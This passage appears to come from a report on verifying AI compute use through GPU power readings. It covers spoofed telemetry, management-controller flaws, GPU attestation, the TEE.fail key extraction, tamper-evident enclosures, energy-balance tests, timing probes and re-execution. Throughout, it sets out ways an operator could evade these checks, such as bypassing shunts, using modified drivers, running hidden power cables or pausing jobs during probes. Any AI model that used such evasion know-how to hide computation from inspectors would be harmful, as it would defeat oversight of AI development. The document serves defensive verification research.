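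The verifier could look for exact repetition in the readings, but an operator could hide it by adding a little noise. A better test would be to make the chip do something the operator can't predict. Monfared and colleagues designed puzzles for a related purpose, to measure how busy a GPU is without trusting its counters. A challenger sends the GPU a calculation that includes a new random number each time, so the GPU can't reuse an earlier answer. The challenger then checks the answer and how long it took.

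Such a puzzle should also cause a rise in power at a moment the operator couldn't have known in advance. An old recording would lack that rise, so the check would catch a simple replay, but not a program that detected the puzzle and added a false peak to the record. Another GPU could also solve the puzzle in place of the one under inspection. Monfared and colleagues describe their puzzles as indicators of use rather than as secure against every attacker.

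Several technologies aim to protect software from the person who runs the server. Trusted execution environments, for example, isolate programs and can sign data. But these technologies can't correct a reading that was already false when it reached them.

### The management controller

A verifier could avoid the driver by taking readings from the management controller. The controller runs independently of the operating system, which protects it against some attacks, but it is a computer with its own software and flaws. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many of these flaws.

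In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, management software from AMI that many servers use. The flaw let attackers bypass the login over the network. On 25 June, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

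Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reported that 36,872 baseboard management controllers were answering requests from the public internet. Without requiring a login, about two-thirds of them gave out data that could help an attacker guess a password. Researchers recovered the passwords of two controllers at an American company that rents out GPU servers, and the company then closed the access.

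At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the researcher HD Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in management controllers from eight vendors. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reported that some of the exposed devices controlled a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and had no login password. Moore singled out OpenBMC, open-source software that Supermicro uses in its newest servers. The next month, his company, runZero, published critical flaws in OpenBMC, including ways to bypass the login and gain extra privileges (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*).

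Most of these attacks would give an operator nothing new, because it already has the administrator's password for its own machines. The flaws in Supermicro's firmware check are more useful to a dishonest operator, because a broken check would let an administrator install firmware the manufacturer never approved. The controller could then report any power figure the operator chose.

Login flaws still matter to verification because an operator caught with false readings could blame an outside intruder, and a verifier might struggle to prove otherwise. Help Net Security describes an HPE controller where an intruder had posted a ransom demand on the login page, so someone had at least changed what the interface displayed.

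These flaws could also make operators less willing to let inspectors in. One type that Moore described lets a user with few privileges take over an administrator's session, so an inspector with a read-only account could change power limits or switch off servers. A country worried about foreign control of its data centres would have good reason to refuse inspectors such an account until the maker had fixed the flaw.

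Petrie and Aarne discuss a newer type of controller that comes as a plug-in module, which a data centre can replace without changing the motherboard. They see it as a possible place for monitoring hardware because it already has access to power readings. But an operator could also remove the module easily, so the verifier would need to seal it in place or be able to recognise a substitute.

### The log and past cases

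Once a reading reaches the operator's log, the operator may be able to change it just by editing a file. An operator could also delete readings and plausibly blame a software failure, since honest operators lose readings too. The verifier would need a rule about gaps, such as counting every missing hour as an hour at full power. Under that rule, nobody could gain by deleting readings, but an honest operator with an unreliable network would lose some of its allowance.

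An encrypted connection would stop a third party from changing the log in transit, but the operator could still change it before sending it. O'Gara and colleagues stress that protection has to cover both the components and the data moving between them. For a power reading, that means protection has to start as close to the sensor as possible.

A limited search of research papers found no public case of an operator falsifying accelerator telemetry to deceive a regulator or inspector. Operators have had little reason to do so, because laws on AI training rely on developers' own estimates of computation rather than on power readings. The absence of cases is weak evidence of what would happen under an agreement that relied on power readings.

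An operator that wanted to cheat would probably start with the software it already controls. One altered monitoring program could change the records of 10,000 GPUs without leaving a physical trace on any board. Signing the readings before they reach that program would block this method. The operator would then have to find a flaw in the firmware, get the manufacturer's help or physically tamper with thousands of servers.

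## Can cryptographic attestation vouch for a reading?

If an accelerator signed its power readings inside the chip, the operator's software could still delete them but could no longer alter them unnoticed. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can already sign attestation statements. NVIDIA added this ability for confidential computing, which lets a customer run work on a rented machine without the machine's owner being able to read or change that work. The statements cover the GPU's identity, firmware and settings, but apparently not its power use.

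### How attestation works

When a manufacturer signs firmware, a device can check where the file came from. In attestation the device does the signing, so an outside party can check which device it is and what firmware it runs. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the details for the H100 by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents. The procedure has five steps:

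1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip. Every GPU has a different key, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate showing that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and calculates a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The GPU mixes some of these hashes with its burned-in secret to make a second key, the attestation key.
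3. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The GPU puts the challenge and the hashes into a report and signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the chain of certificates linking the attestation key to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for each firmware version.

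*EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI systems, explains that the verifier assumes the GPU is in an expected state if every hash matches. Engineers call these hashes "measurements", although they don't measure electricity.

An attestation result describes a system only at the moment the system supplied the evidence, according to the draft internet standard *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026). The firmware should stay the same after that until the next GPU reset, because the hardware blocks changes to firmware once it is loaded (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

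### What NVIDIA's GPUs sign at present

According to Gu and colleagues, an H100's attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier has to know in advance the correct value of each hash it checks, so those hashes could hardly cover a live power reading.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns from attestation. The current version has 31 entries for each GPU, including its model, its unique identity, its firmware and driver versions, and whether secure boot and debugging were on. None is a reading of power, energy or usage.

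Attestation also doesn't cover the driver, which passes on the power readings. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified driver and finding that the GPU still passed. According to a reply, the GPU signs hashes of its stored firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but doesn't check the driver. A GPU could therefore pass attestation while the driver falsified every power reading.

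To close this gap, a verifier could have the server's main processor attest to the driver. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a virtual machine, a self-contained operating system, in encrypted memory that the rest of the server can't read or alter. The processor signs a hash of the software the virtual machine starts with. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks this signed hash together with the GPU's own report. If an approved driver and monitoring program ran inside the virtual machine, the program could sign the power readings it received. This is probably the closest a verifier could get to a signed reading with current hardware.

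However, confidential computing was designed to keep data secret, which conflicts with monitoring. In confidential mode the hardware turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer private data. A developer mode turns them back on, and the attestation report shows when that mode is in use. Gu and colleagues also found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands from the driver but leaves some accompanying bookkeeping data exposed. A hostile server could use that data to repeat, reorder or omit commands. If requests for power readings travel over the same channel, the server might be able to drop some of them, though not change the wattage in a reply.

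NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software seems to keep attestation separate from telemetry. NVIDIA describes an integrity check that runs daily or on demand, apart from the telemetry stream. The GPU signs the evidence for this check, but NVIDIA doesn't say that the GPU also signs the telemetry. However, a Vietnamese news summary by CafeF described a single signed package that included power draw. If attestation and telemetry are separate, a GPU could pass its check while the server sent false power readings. The check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so an H100 enrolled in Fleet Intelligence supplies telemetry without it.

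### A signed energy record

Suppose that a GPU could sign a record containing its running energy total as well as its identity and firmware:

record = (device, energy, time, challenge, firmware)

signature = Sign(secret key, record)

A verifier sends the GPU one challenge at noon on 1 October and another at noon on 2 October. The GPU returns these two records, and each field rules out a different kind of fraud.

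| Field | 1 October | 2 October | Fraud it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | GPU 48213 | GPU 48213 | Impersonation by another chip |
| Running energy total | 2,400 kWh | 2,412 kWh | Hiding energy use in gaps between readings |
| Time on the chip's clock | 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 | Misdating a reading |
| Challenge number | 7301… | 1958… | Replaying an old record |
| Firmware fingerprint | a41f… | a41f… | Running unapproved firmware when the GPU answers |

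The GPU used 12 kilowatt-hours in 24 hours, an average of 500 watts. If the operator's log has lost the readings from eight of those hours, the total still includes the energy used in them. The total doesn't show when the GPU used the energy. It could have drawn 500 watts all day, or drawn 700 watts for about 17 hours and been off for the rest. To see the pattern, a verifier could have the GPU store its readings and add their hash to the record, so one signature would protect the whole batch.

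The energy total would have to survive resets. NVML's current counter restarts when someone reloads the driver, so the GPU would need to keep the total in non-volatile memory that accepts only increases. An operator who had found a way past secure boot might also reset the GPU just after a check, run altered firmware that stopped the counter, and restore the approved version before the next check. The firmware fingerprint would be correct at both checks, and the GPU would appear to have been idle. A signed count of resets would reveal this, as long as the altered firmware couldn't change the count.

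The operator might also delay a challenge to give the GPU extra time. If the verifier accepted only replies that arrived within a minute, a GPU drawing 700 watts could use at most 11.7 watt-hours during the delay, about 0.1 per cent of the day's total. A GPU that didn't reply might be broken, switched off or busy with something the operator wanted to hide. When it came back online, its total would show how much energy it had used. If it never came back, an inspector would need to see the chip.

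None of these fields protects against a false input to the sensor. If the operator had altered the shunt resistors so that a fifth of the current bypassed them, the GPU would have used 15 kilowatt-hours and signed a reading of 12. The signature and every field in the record would still be valid. A sensor that reads 5 per cent low without any tampering would also pass. The fields also don't reveal unlisted chips, because the verifier doesn't know to challenge them and so can't notice a missing reply. The record doesn't include a location either, so a listed GPU could respond from another building.

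NVIDIA's GPUs already have most of what an attested energy record would need. Sample output from NVIDIA's attestation tool contains a challenge, firmware and driver versions, a block of evidence and a certificate. The GPU also keeps an energy total, though it resets. NVIDIA could perhaps add energy and time to the attestation through a firmware update, but nobody else could without its help, because the GPU accepts only firmware NVIDIA has signed.

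### Attacks on the chip's own security

A signed record is only as trustworthy as the chip that holds the signing key. Baker and colleagues give six reasons to doubt the security features of AI chips. The right-hand column shows how each applies to an energy record.

| Challenge | What it could mean for a signed energy record |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Someone may be able to extract the key, as researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features before |
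| Poor security practices | Flaws may reach customers because chip makers rarely have leading outside experts attack their designs |
| Trade-offs with performance | The maker may leave out protections that would slow the chip or delay its release |
| Untrusted supply chain | A designer or manufacturer could build in a hidden weakness |
| Untrusted surroundings | The operator can attack the chip in its own building |
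| Lack of adaptability | A flaw in the hardware may be impossible to fix without replacing the chip |

For the first of these, they cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. But some companies have improved. Publicly known ways around the iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. An operator that owns thousands of GPUs could presumably refuse updates too, so a verifier would need to require updates and check the version in each attestation report.

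The most expensive problem could be that the hardware is hard to adapt. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so even a verifier convinced that a flaw existed might have to accept it for years.

The supply chain matters most between rival states. A Chinese verifier checking an H100's certificates would find that the final one was issued by an American company, and would have to trust that the company hadn't built in a weakness or approved false firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware to the verifier by revoking the manufacturer's key. The operator would then have to trust the verifier not to approve spyware.

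In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can pass attestation falsely. Two attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended the approach to current memory with TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they connected a device between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted traffic. This let them recover attestation keys from Intel processors that still passed as fully trusted and up to date. With these keys they could run work on a GPU outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's confidential-computing attestation.

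Intel (2025) responded that its security design doesn't cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. This limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but it is a much bigger problem for a verifier, because the operator under inspection employs those guards.

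The attack would defeat the arrangement in which a protected virtual machine signs the power readings. An operator with a stolen processor key could present invented readings as coming from an approved monitoring program. The operator might even use one key to fake many servers, unless the verifier required a different listed processor for each. The attack would not directly defeat an energy record signed inside the GPU, because the stolen keys belonged to the main processor.

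The GPU is also harder to attack this way because its memory is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to reach the internal connections is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. But NVIDIA's security model doesn't cover such attacks either, so a verifier has no assurance that the key would be safe from a state laboratory.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

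One response to these weaknesses is to move signing from the accelerator to a separate processor. In FlexHEG, this would be the guarantee processor described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It would have its own secret key and share a protective enclosure with the AI chip and both processors' memory.

A tamper-evident enclosure would show an inspector that someone had opened it. A tamper-responsive one would detect the intrusion and erase the guarantee processor's key, so the device could no longer sign valid records. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the detection circuit separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely. This should matter to countries that fear that a foreign government could disable their chips.

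For power readings, the sensor's position would matter as much as the seal. A guarantee processor that only relayed the accelerator's own reading would sign the same errors. If the processor had its own sensor inside the enclosure, where the power cable enters, an operator would have to break in to divert current around it. That would remove most of the risk of a false input, but unlisted accelerators would remain a problem.

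The guarantee processor could be built into the accelerator's main chip, which would make it hard to remove, or added to existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with the processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected ones in leading AI development. This allows one to four years to change the designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become uncompetitive. If a manufacturer had started in October 2026, the replacement would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027.

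Adding the processor to existing accelerators would be quicker. It could plug into a spare PCIe slot or replace the server's network card. But an operator could detach it more easily, so it would need an enclosure that fits existing servers and doesn't interfere with cooling. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances and 5 per cent if a regulation required it.

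By late 2026 the full design still seemed to be a proposal. The prototype power sensor that Petrie and Aarne mention covers only a small part of what they want the guarantee processor to do. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on software that uses existing confidential-computing hardware to record how a model was trained. Their approach needs no new chips, but it depends on the type of protection that TEE.fail broke.

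### Open designs

A guarantee processor's design would be open source, because the processor is of little use between rivals if either side suspects it contains a backdoor. Current GPUs are harder to check. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million control-register locations on an H100 running in confidential mode and found that 1,042 still returned a value. Public documentation does not explain what all of these registers do, so the researchers could not establish whether leaving them readable was safe.

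Two projects already publish designs for the security functions a guarantee processor would need. OpenTitan, which the British non-profit company lowRISC coordinates with Google and other partners, is a complete security chip with secure boot and its own keys. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a smaller block that a chip maker builds into a larger chip to check firmware and sign attestation reports. OpenTitan has reached commercial production, and Caliptra's developers have released versions for chip makers to use. Both designs could supply the key and signature for an energy record, but a complete guarantee processor would also need a power sensor and new firmware.

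Publishing a design helps outsiders find its flaws. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues described a laboratory that does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware because it is much easier to study. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. To check this, a verifier would have to scan the finished chip and compare its layout with the published code. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

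### Inspecting a sample

A verifier who can't trust every chip can examine some of them. Baker and colleagues suggest routinely inspecting a random sample of tamper-evident enclosures and having experts take apart some of the monitoring devices to compare them with the agreed design.

As with altered boards, the sample can be small even for a large cluster. If an operator has altered 1,000 of 100,000 enclosures, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They could examine 100 a month and have the same chance after three months, as long as the operator couldn't restore the enclosures between visits. If each examination destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, examining 300 would cost $9 million. Checking seals would cost much less, so inspectors could keep destructive tests for a few suspicious cases.

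Such inspections would also bring foreign experts close to valuable equipment. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the host country have accompanied inspectors for decades. Escorts could watch what the inspectors touch, but the operator would have to be kept from learning which enclosures the inspectors had chosen until it was too late to replace them.

Unlike a guarantee processor, sampling doesn't depend on a new invention, but it needs a reliable sign of tampering. Current GPUs have no tamper-evident mechanism for monitoring their use, so inspectors today would have to compare each board with one they knew to be intact. They might spot an altered resistor that way, but probably not a copied key.

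## How can an independent measurement check the readings?

A verifier that doubts an accelerator's sensor can put its own meter on the cable that supplies the server. If the meter and the accelerators' readings disagree by more than their known errors, either someone has falsified a reading or the verifier has misjudged how much power the rest of the server uses. The verifier can also run a job whose power draw it can predict, time how long an accelerator takes to solve a puzzle, or repeat part of the declared work on hardware it trusts.

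### A meter on the power feed

*Power Measurements for Compute Nodes* describes where a meter could go, from the power input of a server room to a single voltage line on a chip. A meter near the building's supply covers a lot of hardware cheaply, but its total includes fans, processors and conversion losses. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring each chip precisely could require redesigning the server to fit interposers, small devices that sit between a chip and its power supply. They also suggest metering the power distribution unit that feeds each server. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would then need 12,500 meters instead of 100,000 interposers.

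GPUs on plug-in cards are easier to meter because each has its own power cable. PowerSensor3, the open-source meter that van der Vlugt and colleagues built, intercepts those cables (Accelerated Computing research group, 2025). For modules on a shared baseboard, a meter on the baseboard's supply could measure all eight GPUs together with the chips that connect them. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that also measures power from outside the accelerator, at high resolution.

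The type of sensor also matters. The Rogowski coil that Kimpson fitted around a GPU's cable responds only to changes in current. On a direct-current cable, it can show how a program's power use varies but not the steady level, which a verifier needs to calculate total energy. To measure that level, the verifier would want its own shunt resistor or a clamp that also senses steady current.

Before installing a meter, the verifier should compare it with a laboratory instrument to find its slope and offset, as with a GPU's own sensor. Repeating the comparison on a few meters each year would show whether they had drifted.

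An operator who can't alter the meter might still bypass it with a second cable. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and to check that the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building match the metered power. They would put the meters in tamper-evident packaging and watch them with cameras. But Petrie and Aarne warn that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken.

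### The energy-balance test

The test compares two estimates of the same quantity. One is the sum of what the GPUs report. The other is the metered power, minus the losses in the power supplies and the power used by everything else in the server:

GPU power ≈ (meter reading × supply efficiency) − power of other components

Summing both sides over time gives the same test for energy. Suppose a server has eight GPUs that each draw 700 watts, or 5,600 watts in total. Its other components use 2,000 watts, and its power supplies are 95 per cent efficient. The meter on the server's input then reads 8,000 watts, of which 7,600 reach the GPUs and other components and 400 are lost in the power supplies.

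If each GPU's sensor has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent, or 17.5 watts, the error in the sum of all eight is about

√8 × 17.5 W ≈ 50 W

If the GPUs draw 5,600 watts, an operator who scaled every reading down by 10 per cent would report 5,040 and hide 560. The hidden power is 11 times the error from the sensors, but it is harder to catch than that ratio suggests, because the verifier doesn't measure the GPUs' power directly. The verifier calculates that power from three other figures, each with its own error.

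If the meter is accurate to 0.5 per cent, it contributes 38 watts of uncertainty after supply losses. Knowing the supplies' efficiency to within one percentage point contributes another 80 watts. The third source is uncertainty about how much power the other components draw. If the three errors are independent and these figures are their standard deviations, the verifier can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The table sets the tolerance at twice the result, so an honest server would appear to under-report by more than the tolerance only about 2 per cent of the time.

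| Uncertainty in the other components | Combined uncertainty | Tolerance | Chance of catching a 560 W under-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 W | 113 W | 227 W | Over 99% |
| 200 W | 224 W | 449 W | 69% |
| 300 W | 317 W | 634 W | 41% |

The test therefore depends mostly on how well the verifier knows the power draw of the server's components other than the accelerators. In Latif and colleagues' air-cooled server, their power draw varied between programs by more than the 560 watts in this example.

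Measuring those parts separately would help. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* describes a system that measures the whole computer's power directly and also attributes it to the processor, GPU and motherboard. The system's designers say the power drawn by the motherboard, voltage regulators and peripheral devices largely doesn't depend on the workload, so a verifier could measure it once and treat it as a constant. That may not be true of large servers, since the unexplained power in Kocher and colleagues' server rose with the load.

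The main processors' own energy readings are another possible source, but according to *HPC HW POWER MONITORING*, Intel's typically differ from external meters by 5 to 10 per cent because the processor estimates its energy use from activity counters and a power model. For processors drawing 700 watts in total, that would be an error of 35 to 70 watts. The readings also pass through the operator's software, so an operator could inflate them to attribute the GPUs' power use to the main processors.

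A meter on the GPUs' own power supply avoids most of this subtraction. If it were accurate to 1 per cent, or 56 watts, the combined uncertainty with the GPUs' sensors would be about 75 watts, and a gap of 560 watts would be easy to detect. The verifier would still have to allow for the position of the sensors, because otherwise a gap like the 9 per cent one on the Frontier supercomputer would make an honest operator appear to be hiding some of its power use.

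The two records also have to cover the same period. Suppose a server's draw jumps from 2,000 to 8,000 watts and the log's clock is one minute behind the meter's. The records will differ by 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which is 1.25 per cent of the energy the server uses in an hour at full power, but only 0.05 per cent of what it uses in a day. A comparison of daily totals tolerates small clock errors, but would also miss a deliberate delay of a few minutes. To catch that, the verifier could compare the times of sudden rises and falls in the two records.

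As with the GPUs' sensors, testing more servers does not reduce a shared error. If the verifier has misjudged the efficiency of one model of power supply, the same 80-watt error appears in every server that uses it. Across 1,000 such servers, the error totals 80 kilowatts, the power draw of 114 GPUs. At a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, checking 1,000 servers whose operators report honestly would flag about 20 of them, so a single failure should lead to further investigation before anyone is accused.

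The energy balance would reveal the altered shunt resistors described earlier. If a fifth of the current bypassed the resistors on all eight GPUs, their combined readings would be 1,120 watts too low, which is well outside even the widest tolerance in the table. The balance would also reveal missing or replayed readings whenever the real power differed enough from the false record.

An operator could pass the test by lowering the meter's total and the GPUs' readings together, for instance by using a cable that bypasses the meter to supply exactly the power missing from the readings. The operator could also wait until the verifier had measured the server, then install more efficient fans and use the power saved for hidden work. Repeating the server measurements at unannounced times would make swapping the fans riskier. If the GPUs' readings are accurate, the test passes regardless of what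 the GPUs are computing.

### Reactor monitoring as a precedent

Nuclear inspectors similarly need trustworthy measurements from equipment inside another country's facilities. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing two practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would read the meters' logs on site, with the owner supervising, so that no device had to transmit data out of the building. The owner could also examine a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions.

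The agency has monitored power as well, at some research reactors. A reactor's heat output follows from the flow of its cooling water and how much the water warms up:

heat output = mass of water per second × specific heat of water × temperature rise

The same formula works for a liquid-cooled data centre, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat. A cluster that draws 7 megawatts would warm 167 kilograms of water a second by 10 degrees Celsius. If the meters on the power feed showed only 6 megawatts, the extra heat would suggest that a cable bypassed them. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt to AI hardware, and point out that data centres usually have cameras already.

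An inspector can infer less from an accurate energy measurement of an AI chip than from one of a nuclear reactor. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel as a by-product of the reactions that release heat, so the heat output limits how much plutonium the reactor can have made. A chip has no fixed ratio between energy and useful arithmetic. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip's utilisation can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have written the program.

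### Test loads

A verifier can separate the GPUs' power from the rest of the server's by changing only the GPUs' workload. It might leave all eight GPUs idle for ten minutes, run a fixed matrix multiplication on them for another ten, and compare the rise in their readings with the rise on the meter. Components that draw constant power don't affect the comparison.

If the load raises the true power of each of eight GPUs from 100 to 600 watts, the total rises by 4,000 watts. With a power supply that is 95 per cent efficient, the meter reading rises by 4,211 watts. GPUs that under-report by 10 per cent would show a rise of 3,600 watts, which is 400 less than the verifier would calculate from the meter after correcting for efficiency. Fans complicate the comparison because they speed up and draw more power as the GPUs get hotter. Holding the fans at a constant speed would remove most of that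 effect, if the server could stay cool enough.

The test also works without an external meter if the verifier knows how much power the load should draw on that model of accelerator, which it could learn by running the same load on accelerators it controls. The prediction will be a range, because many conditions affect the result. Baker and colleagues list number format, data values, temperature, cooling and wear among the things that affect a chip's power or efficiency. Meta also saw throughput vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day when it trained its language model Llama 3. The verifier would have to specify the data and clock speed as well as the program, and record the temperature.

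Short test loads are unreliable for checking the readings. Yang and colleagues ran a 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, and nvidia-smi's power readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts because the sensor has gaps between measurements. A test lasting several minutes, with phases of varied length, would give a fairer result.

The obvious way to cheat is to report accurately only during the test. Altered monitoring software could detect the verifier's program by its name or its unusually regular power pattern, then return to false readings afterwards. The verifier could make this harder by disguising the test as ordinary training and starting it at unpredictable times. A verifier with a meter on the power feed could also compare the meter's readings with the GPUs' before, during and after the test. If a gap between them disappeared as the test began, that would be strong evidence of manipulation.

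### Timing and memory challenges

A GPU that is busy with something else should take longer to solve a puzzle, so Monfared and colleagues have a challenger time the GPU's answers. They built four of these timed puzzles and tested them on an H100 and a T4, which is an older data-centre card.

| Probe | What the GPU has to do | What slows it down | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs to a hash function until one gives a result below a target | Other work using the GPU's cores and memory | T4 |
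| Delay function | Complete a long chain of squarings, each dependent on the last | Other work on the general-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices until a result meets the target | Other work on the tensor cores | H100 |
| Memory residency | Hash scattered parts of a dataset stored in the GPU's memory | Moving the dataset out of that memory | H100 |

The time taken to solve a proof of work depends on luck, so one slow answer is weak evidence. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of n solving times therefore has a relative uncertainty of 1/√n, and the challenger needs about 100 answers to estimate the mean to within 10 per cent. The delay function's solving time varies less because the number of steps is fixed, and it rose almost in proportion to that number.

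On the T4, Monfared and colleagues ran language models alongside the puzzles. Proof of work slowed slightly when run with a model that used about 2 gigabytes of GPU memory, and slowed more with one that used about 9. On the H100, larger models also slowed the matrix puzzle more. This puzzle is probably the most relevant to AI because it competes for the same tensor cores that do most of a model's arithmetic.

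The matrix puzzle is also cheap to check. Multiplying two matrices A and B with 32,768 rows and columns, the size in the experiment, takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. Instead of repeating that, the challenger picks a random vector r and tests whether the claimed product C satisfies

A(Br) = Cr

A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one such test. Monfared and colleagues used five tests, which lowers the maximum chance to 1 in 32 and takes about one two-thousandth of the arithmetic.

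The memory probe gave the clearest result. The researchers stored 60 gigabytes of random data in the H100's memory and asked questions about it at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart. Over 550 measurements, answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory rather than the H100's. A language model with 72 billion parameters, too large for the H100's own memory, pushed some of the data out, and the resulting delay made the model detectable.

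Over ten minutes of testing, the three puzzles that ran continuously raised power use and slowed the language models. The memory probe had no noticeable effect on either power or speed, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory. An 80-gigabyte H100 would have only 20 gigabytes left, enough for a model of about 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The probe is therefore better suited to a GPU that the operator has declared idle than to one declared to be running a large model. If a GPU declared idle reported idle power but responded slowly to the probe, the verifier would have a reason to distrust its power readings.

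All of these probes run on hardware that the operator controls, and the operator can see when a question arrives, so it could pause a hidden job, answer at full speed and resume the job. If each answer took a second and questions came once a minute on average, the hidden job would lose less than 2 per cent of its time. The memory probe makes this harder because the operator would also have to move the hidden job's data out of the way before answering. Continuous puzzles also make it harder, but they use extra power and reduce speed.

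Monfared and colleagues propose detecting when another GPU responds in place of the one being tested by using a fingerprint based on small rounding differences in the chip's arithmetic. The fingerprint identifies only the GPU model, and they accept that an identical GPU could stand in. One spare GPU could respond to proof-of-work challenges for dozens of others unless the verifier challenged them all at once. If the memory probe required every GPU to store a different dataset, a spare could replace only one GPU.

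Monfared and colleagues did not specify how slow an answer must be to count as suspicious, or measure the rates of false alarms and missed detections. So a verifier can't yet say how much a slow answer should count against a plausible power log.

### Re-execution and network taps

Re-execution goes further by checking the declared work itself. An operator training a model saves the model's state at intervals. The verifier picks one of these states at random, resumes training from there on its own hardware using the declared code and data, and checks whether the result roughly matches the next saved state.

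If the verifier's hardware also has a trusted meter, the verifier can compare energy as well as results. Suppose an hour of declared work on eight GPUs uses 5.6 kilowatt-hours when the verifier repeats it, but the meter at the operator's site recorded 6.4 during the original run. The extra 0.8 kilowatt-hours, 12.5 per cent of the recorded total, could come from hotter chips, a less efficient set-up or undeclared work. If such gaps proved small across many samples, an operator could hide less undeclared computation in an accurate power record.

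Baker and colleagues point out that an operator might be able to construct convincing saved states without doing the training, so the verifier needs further tests for forged results. They also note that a fair comparison requires the same kind of chip, which may contain a hidden flaw if the operator's country made it. The verifier could ask the operator to convert the program for a chip the verifier trusts, but the energy figures would no longer match. Imitating the operator's chip in software would avoid the flaw, but one expert Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead at around 10,000 times.

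Re-execution checks only what the operator submits, so the verifier also needs a record that the operator can't rewrite later. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, could provide it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, combines the two as follows:

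1. A tap on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world hashes all traffic in both directions.
2. The verifier receives the hashes but never the data. The operator keeps the data and a list of what each part of it was.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an auditing cluster at the site, with no connection to outside networks.
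4. Separate computers trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party check the hashes, rerun the work and compare their results.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the auditing cluster.

An operator who can't supply data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have failed, and the two sides need an agreed procedure to find out which. To make reruns exact, the operator would have to record the type of chip, the model's parameters, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together.

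The verifier can keep the workload manageable by checking a random sample of the records. If it checks 3,000 and all pass, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of all the records are false, however many there are. This result covers only work that crossed the tap and was recorded.

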